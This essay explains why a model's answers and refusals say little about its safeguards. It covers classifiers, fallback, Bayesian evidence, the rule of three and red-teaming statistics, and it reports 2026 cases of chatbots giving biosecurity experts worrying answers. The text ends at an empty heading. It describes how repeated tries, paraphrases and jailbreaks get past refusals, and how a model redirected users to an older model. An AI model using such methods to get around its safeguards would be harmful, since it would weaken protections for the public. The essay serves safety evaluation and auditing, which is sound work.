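# What a model's answer shows about its safeguards: the limits of outside testing and auditing

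## How a deployed AI system comes to answer or refuse

AI safeguards are the measures that keep a deployed AI system, such as ChatGPT or Claude, from giving its users harmful help. Some act before the model writes anything, some while it writes, and some only after the user has read the answer. The strictest guard against a few severe dangers, chiefly biological and chemical weapons and large cyberattacks. Journalists, academics, government institutes and ordinary users try to find out how well these measures work. Most have only black-box access, meaning they can only send inputs and read outputs, so they ask sensitive questions and examine the answers.

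A model's answer is weak evidence about its safeguards, because several separate systems handle a request and most of them leave no trace in the reply. The answer can be the same whether the company meant to allow it, the safeguards have a gap, or nobody noticed a mistake.

A user might ask an AI system, "How does bird flu spread, and why do some strains pass between people more easily than others?" The user could be a nurse, a school pupil, or someone beginning to plan serious harm. Knowledge that can be used for both good and harm is called dual-use. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of how their systems process such questions.

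### What training has already settled

How a system responds depends partly on choices made before anyone uses it. Some developers remove dangerous material from the model's training text. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists this practice as data filtering in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025). A model that never learned a detail will give a vague answer, and the user cannot tell whether it lacks the information or is withholding it.

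The developer then gives the model refusal training, which teaches it to turn down certain requests. In the older form of this training, the model learned either to answer in full or to refuse, depending on how the request sounded. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give an example from OpenAI's o3 model, which fully answered a neutrally worded prompt but refused a more sinister-sounding one that asked for exactly the same technical information.

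Their replacement judges the output and pays less attention to the apparent motive. The model first studies worked examples, which teach it to choose between a direct answer, a "safe-completion" that stays general and leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that points to something else. In a second stage, two scoring models rate each answer it produces, one for safety (*s*) and one for helpfulness (*h*), both on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward is the product:

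*r* = *h* · *s*

A clearly unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is. A curt refusal is safe but still gets little, because its helpfulness, *h*, is low. The highest-reward response to a borderline request is therefore often a partial answer, or a refusal that offers useful alternatives. A response counts as unsafe if it provides "meaningful facilitation", meaning that it would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. The one exception depends on the user's motive. If the user states a clear wish to do harm, the model should decline to give even general information that the policy would otherwise allow.

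The model will probably answer the bird flu question with a fluent overview. The user may not be able to tell from the text whether the model treated the question as harmless and answered it fully, or treated it as risky and left something out.

A deployed system can also treat the same question differently depending on the user's account. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trained its current flagship model with a second, more cautious refusal boundary that it can switch on for users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

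### Classifiers, fallback and trusted access

A deployed system also includes classifiers, separate models that score requests or answers and can block or flag them. OpenAI runs two tiers on every Astra conversation. A fast classifier checks only whether the topic involves biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. The bird flu question presumably does, so it goes to a slower model, the "safety reasoner", which checks the response against OpenAI's list of threats and blocks it if it falls in a high-risk category. For some higher-risk uses, the system also checks the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it writes. If these resemble the patterns that precede harmful content, the system stops sending text to the user while another check runs, then either resumes or blocks the response.

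The user sees only an answer, perhaps with a short pause in the middle, or a block. OpenAI can tell which stage was triggered and why. An answer that the first classifier flagged and the second cleared looks the same to the user as one that neither flagged.

Anthropic handles this more visibly. When a classifier flags a biology request to Claude Fable 5, the system passes the request to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability, in a process called fallback. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the user sees a notice, and the reply is labelled with the name of the model that wrote it. The block can come before the answer starts or partway through. Something the user never typed can trigger it, because the checks also cover files, search results and the system's memory of earlier chats. Developers who reach Fable through Anthropic's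 programming interface instead receive a code giving the reason for the stop, unless they have set up fallback themselves. Opus 5 also has its own classifiers and fallbacks, according to a companion page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

If someone copies such an answer without the label, readers of the copy will attribute Opus's words to Fable.

Under trusted access, a developer loosens the safeguards for some users after checking who they are or what their work is for. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as a single model with different levels of safeguards, the first open to everyone and the second only to approved users. The newer Mythos 5.2 is also open only to vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI runs a similar scheme for life-science organisations, in which monitoring continues and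 the highest-risk kinds of help stay blocked. A screenshot from a virologist's approved account could therefore show an answer that the same company would withhold from the public, without any sign in the wording that the account had special access.

### After the answer has gone out

Offline monitoring is the review of conversations after delivery. At OpenAI, accounts that reach certain risk thresholds get a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one. The company may then watch the account more closely, tighten its blocking, suspend it or ban it. In egregious cases it may also notify the police, according to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025). According to the Frontier Model Forum, abuse monitoring that follows a user's behaviour over time can identify someone who is systematically gathering dangerous information, even if no single prompt triggers a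 filter.

Later review does not change an answer the user has already received. If a reviewer flags a conversation the next morning, an outsider who reads the text the user saved the night before will not learn of the flag. The user finds out only if the company acts on the account, and perhaps not even then, since the company may monitor the account more closely without telling the user.

OpenAI expects some harmful uses to escape automated detection. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), the company said that human monitoring and enforcement must quickly identify those uses. Only OpenAI's own records could help to estimate how many escape both.

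### Three readings of the same answer

Suppose the user receives four paragraphs on bird flu, and the last goes into more detail about what makes a strain spread than the user expected. Testers would call this compliance, meaning that the model did what the request asked, in whole or in part. When a model complies, its safeguards could be in any of three quite different states.

The developer may have weighed the benefit and risk of such an answer and decided to permit it. In that case, the policy lets the model explain textbook virology, the fourth paragraph is textbook virology, and every safeguard worked as intended.

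Another possibility is a safeguard gap, a kind of forbidden request that the safeguards regularly let through. In this case, the policy forbids the fourth paragraph, but the people who built the classifier's training data never thought of questions phrased this way. Anyone who phrases the question this way will get the paragraph, whether they ask today or next week.

The last possibility is an unnoticed harmful output, meaning a forbidden, harmful answer that reached the user without any safeguard flagging it. The classifier normally blocks this kind of request, but it scored this one slightly below the blocking threshold, and no later review flagged the conversation.

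The four paragraphs are identical in each story, and none contains a notice. The last two readings can also overlap, since a gap is a standing weakness and an unnoticed output is a single event that a gap may well have produced. In a further variant, the forbidden answer goes out, offline monitoring flags it within the hour and the company bans the account. The saved text is still the same, even though the output was harmful and somebody noticed it.

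If the model gives the fourth paragraph in all twenty of twenty attempts, a one-off slip is an unlikely explanation. The result still doesn't show whether the developer permits the answer or the safeguards have a gap, because either could produce it. An outsider needs the policy to distinguish the two, and the developer's logs to learn whether anyone flagged the answer afterwards. The probability of each explanation also depends on how often each kind of case occurs, which the answers don't show.

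### Why developers allow so much, and say so little about the line

Developers commonly permit answers on dangerous-sounding topics, and they have reasons for doing so. This makes the first reading plausible.

Biological knowledge that could be misused also does a great deal of good. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that makers of live vaccines must grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril was developed from research on toxic components of snake venom. Epidemiology centres on how diseases spread, and OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announces sponsored access to a specialised model for developers working on epidemiological modelling and early detection of outbreaks, among other things. A system that refused every question about transmission would first fail the people doing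 this kind of work.

Another reason is that much of the material is already public. Developers worry about uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than with other available means. A paragraph found in every introductory textbook gives almost none. But the policy that Yuan and colleagues describe also counts procedural guidance and troubleshooting as facilitation, and a model might assemble either from public sources. An answer may therefore be harmful even if every fact in it is public.

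Developers also rely on the other safeguards behind the model. OpenAI writes that it is less concerned about a single response getting past one layer of defence, because it hypothesises that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, says this would take weeks or months, long enough for detection and intervention. It takes this from OpenAI's research, however, so it adds no independent support. The hypothesis is plausible for a novice trying to make a known pathogen, the case OpenAI mainly has in mind here. It seems weaker for an expert who lacks one piece of the necessary knowledge and would need far fewer conversations. OpenAI concedes that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how people would make such weapons.

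Outsiders can see only the outline of the rule that separates permitted answers from forbidden ones, so they cannot reliably check an answer against it. Anthropic names the broad topics on which Fable falls back, including virology and toxicology, and OpenAI has published the principle of meaningful facilitation, but the exact thresholds mostly remain internal. The safeguards chapter of the Astra card is a public summary of an internal report, and OpenAI says the fuller version contains details that could be useful to attackers. This reasoning is hard to fault, since a precise description of what a classifier blocks also reveals what it lets through. However, it leaves honest testers guessing at the rule they are testing against. OpenAI also expects its enforcement thresholds to keep changing, and they already differ from one product to another.

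### Why a refusal proves little either

Sometimes a refusal shows only that a system blocks a wide range of queries, so refusals don't always count in the developer's favour. Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked so that it could release the model for other uses while it worked on a finer-grained classifier. Somebody who asked the bird flu question in those weeks would probably have been blocked, and might have inferred that Anthropic considered the topic dangerous, when the system was hardly distinguishing between biology queries at all.

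The revised classifier of August 2026 lets far more everyday health and educational questions through. It still keeps a "safety margin", a band of requests that Anthropic blocks out of caution even though they are very likely benign. Blocks on harmless content are false positives. The errors that matter for safety are false negatives, where the classifier fails to catch harmful content, and counting refused homework questions doesn't show how many of those there are. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* states that Fable models will also continue to block professional biologists' queries while the company sets up an access programme with the US government.

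A block can also be triggered by something that has little to do with the question, such as an attached file or a stricter account setting. Conversely, an outside tester could mistake a working safeguard for compliance. The Frontier Model Forum's list of experimental or proposed measures includes "tar pitting", in which a system that detects harmful use slows down or gives useless or wrong information without telling the user.

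A refusal shows only how a system responds to the wording the user tried. The system may refuse a blunt question every time and still answer a user who keeps rephrasing it. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should prevent, and a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a field. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type, and aims to make them take a lot of time and resources to find.

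Developers pay for red-teaming, which means trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. Ordinary users who are refused often cannot tell whether the model declined or a classifier stepped in, but OpenAI gave some of its outside red-teamers for Astra more than black-box access, including feedback on which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. Even with this access, few testers have all the skills they need. OpenAI noted in 2025 that most expert red-teamers know too little biology to judge whether an output is dangerous, and that most biologists have no practice in breaking models, so it puts them on the same teams for its most sophisticated tests.

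## What one answer can prove, worked out in numbers

The chance that a given answer is a failure depends on how good the safeguards are and how many of the requests are forbidden. Suppose a system receives 100,000 sensitive requests, and the developer's policy forbids answering 1% of them. The safeguards stop 95% of the forbidden requests, but they also stop 10% of the permitted ones.

That makes 1,000 forbidden requests, of which the model answers 50, and 99,000 permitted requests, of which it answers 89,100. Users receive 89,150 answers in all, and 50 of them (0.056%) are failures, meaning answers that the policy forbids. An answer picked at random has about a 1 in 1,800 chance of being a failure.

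The general formula is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis once some evidence is in. Write *F* for "the policy forbids this request", *A* for "the system answered it", and read the vertical bar as "given that":

P(*F* | *A*) = P(*A* | *F*) · P(*F*) / [P(*A* | *F*) · P(*F*) + P(*A* | not *F*) · P(not *F*)]

With the numbers above, this is (0.05 × 0.01) / (0.05 × 0.01 + 0.90 × 0.99), or 0.056% again. Other assumptions give very different results:

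| Share of requests that are forbidden | Share of those that the safeguards stop | Forbidden requests answered | Permitted requests answered | Failures as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 50 | 89,100 | 0.056% |
| 1% | 50% | 500 | 89,100 | 0.56% |
| 50% | 95% | 2,500 | 45,000 | 5.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 25,000 | 45,000 | 36% |

The safeguards are equally good in the first and third rows, yet the share of answers that are failures is more than ninety times as high in the third. In the second row, the safeguards let through half of the forbidden requests, yet more than 99% of the answers are still legitimate. Refusals are just as hard to interpret. In the first row, only 950 of the 10,850 refused requests, about 9%, are forbidden.

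To use the formula, an outsider needs to know the block rate, the share of forbidden requests that the safeguards stop, which is what the outsider was trying to find out. The outsider also doesn't know what share of requests are forbidden.

### Weighing an answer as evidence

The outsider can also compare how well two hypotheses about the safeguards predict the answer. Suppose weak safeguards stop 50% of forbidden requests and strong ones stop 95%. If everyone agrees that the policy forbids a certain request, weak safeguards let the answer through with probability 0.50 and strong ones with probability 0.05. The ratio of these probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, is 10, so the answer favours weak safeguards over strong ones by 10 to 1.

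Bayes' rule has a short form for this purpose, which Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies to safety tests of AI models:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Someone who starts out thinking strong safeguards are four times as likely as weak ones gives weak safeguards odds of 1 to 4, or a probability of 20%. If the model then answers one plainly forbidden request, the odds rise to 10 to 4, or a probability of 71%.

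An answer to a permitted request has no such effect. If weak and strong safeguards both let 90% of permitted requests through, the ratio is 0.90 / 0.90 = 1 and the odds don't change. Strong safeguards may block slightly more permitted requests, which would raise the ratio a little above 1.

Most real cases fall in between, because developers don't publish their exact thresholds and the outsider has to guess whether the policy forbids the request. Much of what looks like uncertainty about the safeguards is therefore uncertainty about the policy. A tester who is 90% sure that the request is forbidden gets a likelihood ratio of 4 instead of 10. At 50% the ratio drops to about 1.5, and for a request drawn blindly from the stream in the opening example it is 1.005.

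Refusals count as evidence too. A refusal of a plainly forbidden request has probability 0.95 under strong safeguards and 0.50 under weak ones, so it favours "strong" by 1.9 to 1. Four independent refusals outweigh one answer. One answer to twenty such requests is the expected result at a 95% block rate, so someone who gets that result should think the safeguards are strong, even though the one answer alone would suggest they were weak.

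### Showing a failure and showing that there are none

A single forbidden answer proves that the system can produce one, however many other requests it refuses. Refusals, however numerous, never prove that no request would get a forbidden answer.

The classic statement of this asymmetry is Dijkstra's remark, in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1969), that testing a program can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. His example was a circuit at his university that multiplied pairs of 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ such pairs, and at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. A tester who treats the circuit as a black box can therefore try only a sample, which may miss whole classes of critical multiplications. Dijkstra concluded that a convincing demonstration requires looking at how the mechanism is built. In his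 1972 lecture *The Humble Programmer*, he went further and asked programmers to develop a proof of correctness along with the program.

The remark has exceptions. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that if a function has a finite set of inputs, a tester can try them all. This is little help with a language model, because there are far too many possible prompts to try. The model also normally picks its words with some randomness, so it may later answer a prompt it once refused.

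Kaur also quantifies the asymmetry. Suppose a testing procedure wrongly reports a harmful output with probability ε. A reproduced finding then favours "the model can do this" over "it cannot" by 1/ε to 1, which is 20 to 1 if ε is 5%. When the output is rare, a clean result from any test of realistic size is nearly as likely if the model can produce the output as if it can't, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

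### What a run of clean answers does show

A test with no failures still sets an upper bound on the failure rate. If each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no failures in 300 independent random trials, the rate is below about 1% at 95% confidence.

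Medicine adopted the rule early. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it when they read of a complication rate of zero or have not yet had a disaster with a procedure themselves. They recommended it for samples of more than 30.

A failure rate at the 1% ceiling would mean 10,000 failures in a million requests of the kind tested. If the test covered only forbidden requests, and these make up 1% of the million, the number falls to 100. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that even a rate of one in a million produces about one harmful output a day, on average, in a system that handles a million queries daily. Lowering the rule-of-three ceiling to one in a million would take three million trials without a failure.

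The total also depends on what the tester counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies rate by volume in the same way, under three definitions of failure. The strict one counts only harmful answers, the middle one adds any other answer that isn't a refusal, and the broad one adds gibberish. The middle definition would count a harmless partial answer as an incident, though the developer may have trained the model to give such answers.

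The "95%" means that if the true rate were 1% or more, a clean run of 300 would happen at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%. Calculating that would require a prior, a view of the likely rates before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that supposedly neutral priors can give conflicting advice, and that a cautious upper limit may backfire when people use it in later calculations. After 300 clean trials, a common neutral prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives an average estimate of 0.33%. Another, the Jeffreys prior, favours rates near 0 and 1 and gives 0.17%. A planner who took the 1% ceiling as the expected rate would prepare for three to six times as many failures as these estimates imply.

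Testers can also miss failures that did occur. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of medical trials, includes a question about how thorough the detection was, and then gives the rule of three. If a grader overlooks half of the harmful answers, finding none in 300 trials puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 2% instead of 1%.

When the question is how often a model fails, rather than whether it can fail at all, a test with no failures can be stronger evidence than a test with one. Kaur compares two hypotheses, one with twice the harm rate of the other, on a test of 520 prompts. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a test with no failures favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. A single failure also favours the lower rate, by about 7 to 1, because about five failures would be expected at the higher rate. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a test with no failures favours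 the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1, and a single failure favours the higher rate by 1.5 to 1. Kaur works for the research lab of a security company and the paper is a preprint, but the mathematics is elementary and easy to check. A test of a few hundred prompts can therefore be good evidence about common failures, but it provides almost no evidence about the rare and severe ones that the strictest safeguards are meant to prevent.

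### Asking the same thing again

A user who gets a refusal can simply try again. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

For *p* = 1% and *k* = 100, this comes to 63%. So if nothing changes between tries, safeguards that stop 99 tries in 100 will probably fail at least once against someone who spends an afternoon making 100 tries.

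To measure the effect of repetition, Angell and colleagues gave five small open models 313 undisguised harmful requests. They first took one answer per request, with the model always choosing its most probable next word, and then 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6% to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B. The number of samples also changed the models' ranking, with Llama looking no worse than Qwen2.5-7B after a few samples but worse after about a thousand.

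Another model graded the answers, and the formula also applies to its mistakes. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would label at least one answer from a perfectly safe model "harmful" on 63% of the requests. The low Olmo figure suggests that this grader's errors are rarer than that, at least on Olmo's answers, so they probably don't account for most of the Llama result. The percentages don't carry over to a large commercial service, because these are small models tested without the classifiers and account monitoring such a service has.

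The formula doesn't hold when tries are not independent or have different values of *p*. Suppose 1 request in 100 always gets a forbidden answer and the other 99 never do. The average rate is 1%, but somebody who picks one request at random and sends it 100 times has a 1% chance of success, not the 63% the formula gives. Real systems probably lie between these extremes. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives each request its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. With an average of 1% and most requests close to zero (parameters 0.1 and 9.9), at least one of 100 tries succeeds about 22% of the time.

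The chance of a harmful answer also varies with wording. Angell and colleagues had a model write 25 innocent paraphrases of each request. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst paraphrase. A single failure rate can hardly describe such a request, and a tester who tried one wording a thousand times would have measured the rate for that wording only.

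A deployed service can also respond to repeated attempts by applying stricter settings to the account, as Astra can, which makes later tries less likely to succeed than earlier ones. An attacker who learns from each refusal raises the chance of success on later tries.

Similar test prompts tend to fail or pass together, so they provide less information than the same number of independent prompts. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of a family of similar prompts and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, 300 prompts provide about as much information as 88 independent ones. If none of them fails, the ceiling on the failure rate is then roughly 3.4% instead of 1%. Kaur acknowledges that the correction is approximate.

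Published figures often leave out what a reader needs to make such a correction. Kaur gives the example of the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, but didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate the rate per prompt, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%, but not the rate for the individual responses that users receive.

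Some methods can estimate the probability of rarer failures than counting can. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activations to make an unsafe version of it. They then sample harmful answers from that version and weight each one by how probable it would have been from the original. With 500 samples they can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, for which the rule of three would need 30,000 clean trials. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that the highest probability in a set of queries grows predictably as the set grows, and used this to forecast failures for up to about a thousand times as many queries as they tested. But Angell and colleagues' method requires the model's weights, the numbers that define it, so somebody with only black-box access to a commercial system cannot use it.

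### Random samples and deliberate attacks

The rule of three assumes random trials, but red-teamers pick the requests most likely to get past the safeguards. If they succeed in 30 of 100 attempts, nobody can infer that 30% of all forbidden requests get through, because ordinary users word their requests differently. Red-teaming shows whether somebody with a given amount of skill, time and access can cause a failure, but estimating how often failures happen in a population requires a random sample from it.

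Outsiders have trouble with both. They have no list of real requests to sample from, so they usually use a published set of test prompts. Kaur points out that a clean result on such a set puts no limit on the failure rate in real use unless something links the two, because all the failures could involve requests that are common in real use but rare in the test set. When Kaur compared two well-known test sets with 9,089 real user queries, the test prompts were over three times as similar to each other as to the queries. This shows that the sets don't resemble ordinary use, but they may still resemble what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

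Attacks should be counted by campaign, not by prompt. An expert who sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial in Kaur's terms. A second trial requires a different person, with nothing carried over from the first. How much evidence one campaign provides depends on how well it separates strong safeguards from weak ones. Suppose a team breaks weak safeguards 90% of the time and strong ones 10% of the time. If the team fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.10, or 9 to 1 in favour of "strong". By Kaur's calculation, a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to reach the same ratio if the harm rates being compared are 0.1% and 0.05%.

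Now suppose the team is so good that it breaks strong safeguards 85% of the time. A failed campaign then favors strong safeguards by only 1.5 to 1, and a successful one is almost no evidence either way, because the team nearly always succeeds. For this reason, the attack success rate, the share of attacks that obtain forbidden help, is a poor measure of safeguards. If OpenAI is right to expect universal jailbreaks in any such model, the fact that a skilled team found one is weak evidence about how good the safeguards are. The time and effort it took would be better evidence.

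The 90% and 10% here are Kaur's illustrative figures. To measure the 90%, testers need a reference model known to have the weakness, and almost no laboratory reports how often its red team succeeds against such a model.

### Auditors who choose as they go

Many auditors try a few cases, follow up whatever looks weak, and stop when they have seen enough, rather than sampling at random or making a single all-out attack. Ordinary significance tests aren't valid when used this way. A tester who checks for significance after every case, and can stop at any moment, will eventually get a statistically significant result even if the system has no fault. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) develops a test that stays valid however the auditor chooses the next group of cases and whenever the auditor stops.

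They compare two hypotheses. The model's hypothesis is that the system meets a target success rate on every group of inputs that makes up at least a set share of the whole. The auditor's hypothesis is that the auditor's strategy will find, within a set number of cases, a group that falls short of that rate. In safeguard testing, such a group would be close to a safeguard gap.

The test works like a series of bets. Suppose the target is to stop 90% of forbidden requests, and the auditor suspects that the true figure for one kind of request is 70%. The auditor starts with a stake of 1. Each forbidden answer multiplies the stake by 0.30 / 0.10 = 3, and each block multiplies it by 0.70 / 0.90, or about 0.78. If the system meets its target for every kind of request, the stake cannot grow on average, whichever kind the auditor tests next. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, so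 reaching 20 counts as finding a fault. If the first three requests all get forbidden answers, the stake reaches 27, which is enough.

It is harder to establish that a system passes the audit. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do better than chance at rejecting the auditor's hypothesis before the budget runs out, because the auditor might still find something. A pass then shows only that this auditor's strategy failed. It applies to the whole system only if the strategy is certain, given enough cases, to find a failing group if one exists. In their simulations with science questions, auditors who fixed their sampling plan in advance often passed systems the researchers had built a fault into. An auditor who already knew where the fault lay needed only 15 to 25 cases to expose it.

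The guarantee has other conditions that matter for misuse. The auditor may choose any group of cases but must then draw from it at random, so the guarantee doesn't cover a red-teamer who writes the single most promising prompt. The scores must be correct. Responses must also depend only on the request, which is doubtful for a service that tightens its settings as an account looks more suspicious.

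Zhou and colleagues tested the method on science questions and on a system that reads clinical notes, not on safeguards against misuse. They looked only for faulty groups that made up at least 5% of the inputs, whereas forbidden requests make up just 1% of the 100,000 requests in the example. An auditor of that system would first have to assemble a population of forbidden requests, which again requires knowing the policy, and could still miss a gap that covers one in fifty of them. The auditor could lower the minimum group size, but would then probably need more cases.

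## Published conversations and single reported bypasses

Public arguments about safeguards usually start from a published conversation or a single reported bypass, which is much less evidence than a random sample or an audit would provide. Others then have to judge how worried to be. This happened twice in the first half of 2026. In April, the New York Times reported on conversations in which chatbots had given alarming answers to biosecurity experts. In June, researchers at Amazon reported that they had got past some of Claude Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government restricted the model three days after its launch.

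### The biosecurity transcripts

AI companies ask a small group of scientists to check their products for catastrophic risks. Some of them gave the Times more than a dozen conversations with chatbots, including publicly available chatbots. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* reprints the Times article in full.

Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, supplied chats with OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. A scientist in the Midwest, who asked for anonymity, had asked Google's Deep Research, a tool that writes long reports, about making a virus that once caused a pandemic. The tool returned 8,000 words of instructions. The scientist said they weren't entirely accurate but could still have significantly helped someone with bad intentions.

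David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, described a conversation with an AI model in the summer of 2025 that shook him. He was testing the product for its maker before release, and a confidentiality agreement kept him from naming it. The company later added some safeguards, which he thought insufficient. His account is therefore evidence about the pre-release version, and nobody outside the company can tell what the public version would have answered.

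The Times showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, said the chats with logistical details could help skilled biologists brainstorm and refine an attack. Others pointed to research suggesting that AI models could be misused for biological warfare. The article doesn't report how many of the seven experts thought any particular answer was dangerous.

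All three companies replied that the chats didn't contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Google added that its biology experts had reviewed Esvelt's Gemini chats, which came from an earlier model, and had found the information public and harmless. It also said its newest models would no longer answer the "more serious" questions, including the one about the virus. The companies disputed how useful the answers would be to an attacker, but not that their chatbots had written them.

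Everyone in this exchange has some stake in it. Esvelt has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, and he wants companies to withhold much more biological information from unapproved users. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, and the companies are defending their products. Esvelt also held back some chats because he thought they were too dangerous to share. That was surely right, but it means readers are least able to check the most serious evidence.

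### How well the companies' replies hold up

The companies' joint reply, "not enough detail to cause harm," concerns whether a transcript would suffice on its own. But experienced people, Kuhn said, often have less trouble making a virus than turning it into a weapon, so an answer far short of a complete plan might still supply a part that an expert lacked. Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could build a virus at all, but he too was worried about experienced actors. Under OpenAI's policy, as Yuan and colleagues describe it, the test is whether an answer materially lowers the barrier to harm, which is closer to Kuhn's concern than to the companies' reply.

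OpenAI addressed this question in one case. ChatGPT had told Esvelt that it wouldn't help model the spread of biological material, and then modelled the airborne spread of pollen anyway. A spokesperson said that this did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm". That may well be true, since pollen is harmless to most people and the model may have distinguished it from pathogens. But the model had listed pollen among the things it wouldn't help with. The contradiction shows that the model was inconsistent but doesn't show that its answer was harmful.

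The companies' case is stronger for novices. Some uplift research, including a study that AI companies backed, has found that chatbots teach beginners certain laboratory skills but don't help much with the full range of tasks needed to make a virus. This research doesn't address Kuhn's argument, which was about skilled people. Kuhn and Hanke read the transcripts and judged that an expert could gain from them, but they didn't measure any gain, and experts can also get ideas from colleagues, journals and search engines.

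Google argued that the information was public, which is probably true of most of the individual facts. But the chatbots also selected and organized them. Gemini ranked threats to livestock by the damage they could do, and Deep Research put scattered material into a single document. This might save an attacker ten minutes or several months. The article doesn't show which, because it reports no comparison with what the same person could have found without the chatbot.

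In August 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a physician whom they accused of preparing a poison attack. An investigator told the Times that the physician had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search. OpenAI replied that, according to public reports, he had looked for information that was already available online. Both statements can be true, so even this criminal case shows only that an alleged attacker used chatbots. It leaves open whether they helped him more than a library would have.

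The reply that the chats came from an older Gemini model is the weakest of the three, at least as an answer about the past, because people could use that model while Google offered it. The Times notes that older versions often remain available after an update, and cites a new report in which Google's latest model did worse than other leading models at refusing high-risk biology questions.

If a new model refuses a question that an old one answered, the change also doesn't prove that the old safeguards failed. They may have had a gap that Google has since closed, or Google may have permitted the answer at the time and later tightened its rules out of caution. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, told the Times that her company accepts some over-refusal of biology questions out of caution.

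### When Claude offered an older model

Esvelt said Anthropic had adjusted Claude's filters so that it would refuse to discuss a particular microbe that threatens agriculture. When the Times asked Claude certain questions about the microbe, it refused and suggested that the reporters continue with a previous version. Sanderford said this suggestion was intentional because older models were less likely to provide harmful information. The reporters switched to the older model, which described in detail the conditions in which the microbe could devastate a crop.

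On one reading, the safeguards worked. Anthropic kept its more capable model away from a sensitive topic and passed the user to a model it considered less dangerous, which gave an answer the policy allows. Plant pathologists and farmers need to know when a crop disease spreads, so it's understandable that a company would permit such an answer. On the other reading, the safeguards had a gap, because Anthropic had decided that Claude shouldn't discuss this threat and the product directed the user to a Claude model that would.

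The same few facts fit both readings. To choose between them, an outsider would need to know Anthropic's policy on this microbe for each of the two models, and whether the older model's details were accurate and went beyond what the policy allowed. The article doesn't name the two versions, so others can't repeat the test with any confidence.

The reporters' experience doesn't refute Sanderford's explanation, because her claim compares two rates. Suppose the older model gives harmful detail in one in five such conversations, and the newer one would do so in three in five if nothing blocked it. She would be right, and the reporters would still have had a 20% chance of getting harmful detail on a single attempt.

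An answer from the older model probably carries less risk than an unblocked answer from the newer one, but it can only give the user more than a plain refusal would. Sanderford defended the design by the first comparison, and the article presents what happened as a problem because of the second. The right comparison depends on what users do after a plain refusal. The offer adds some risk if most would give up, but very little if most would switch to an older model or another company's chatbot anyway.

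### Fable 5 and the Amazon report

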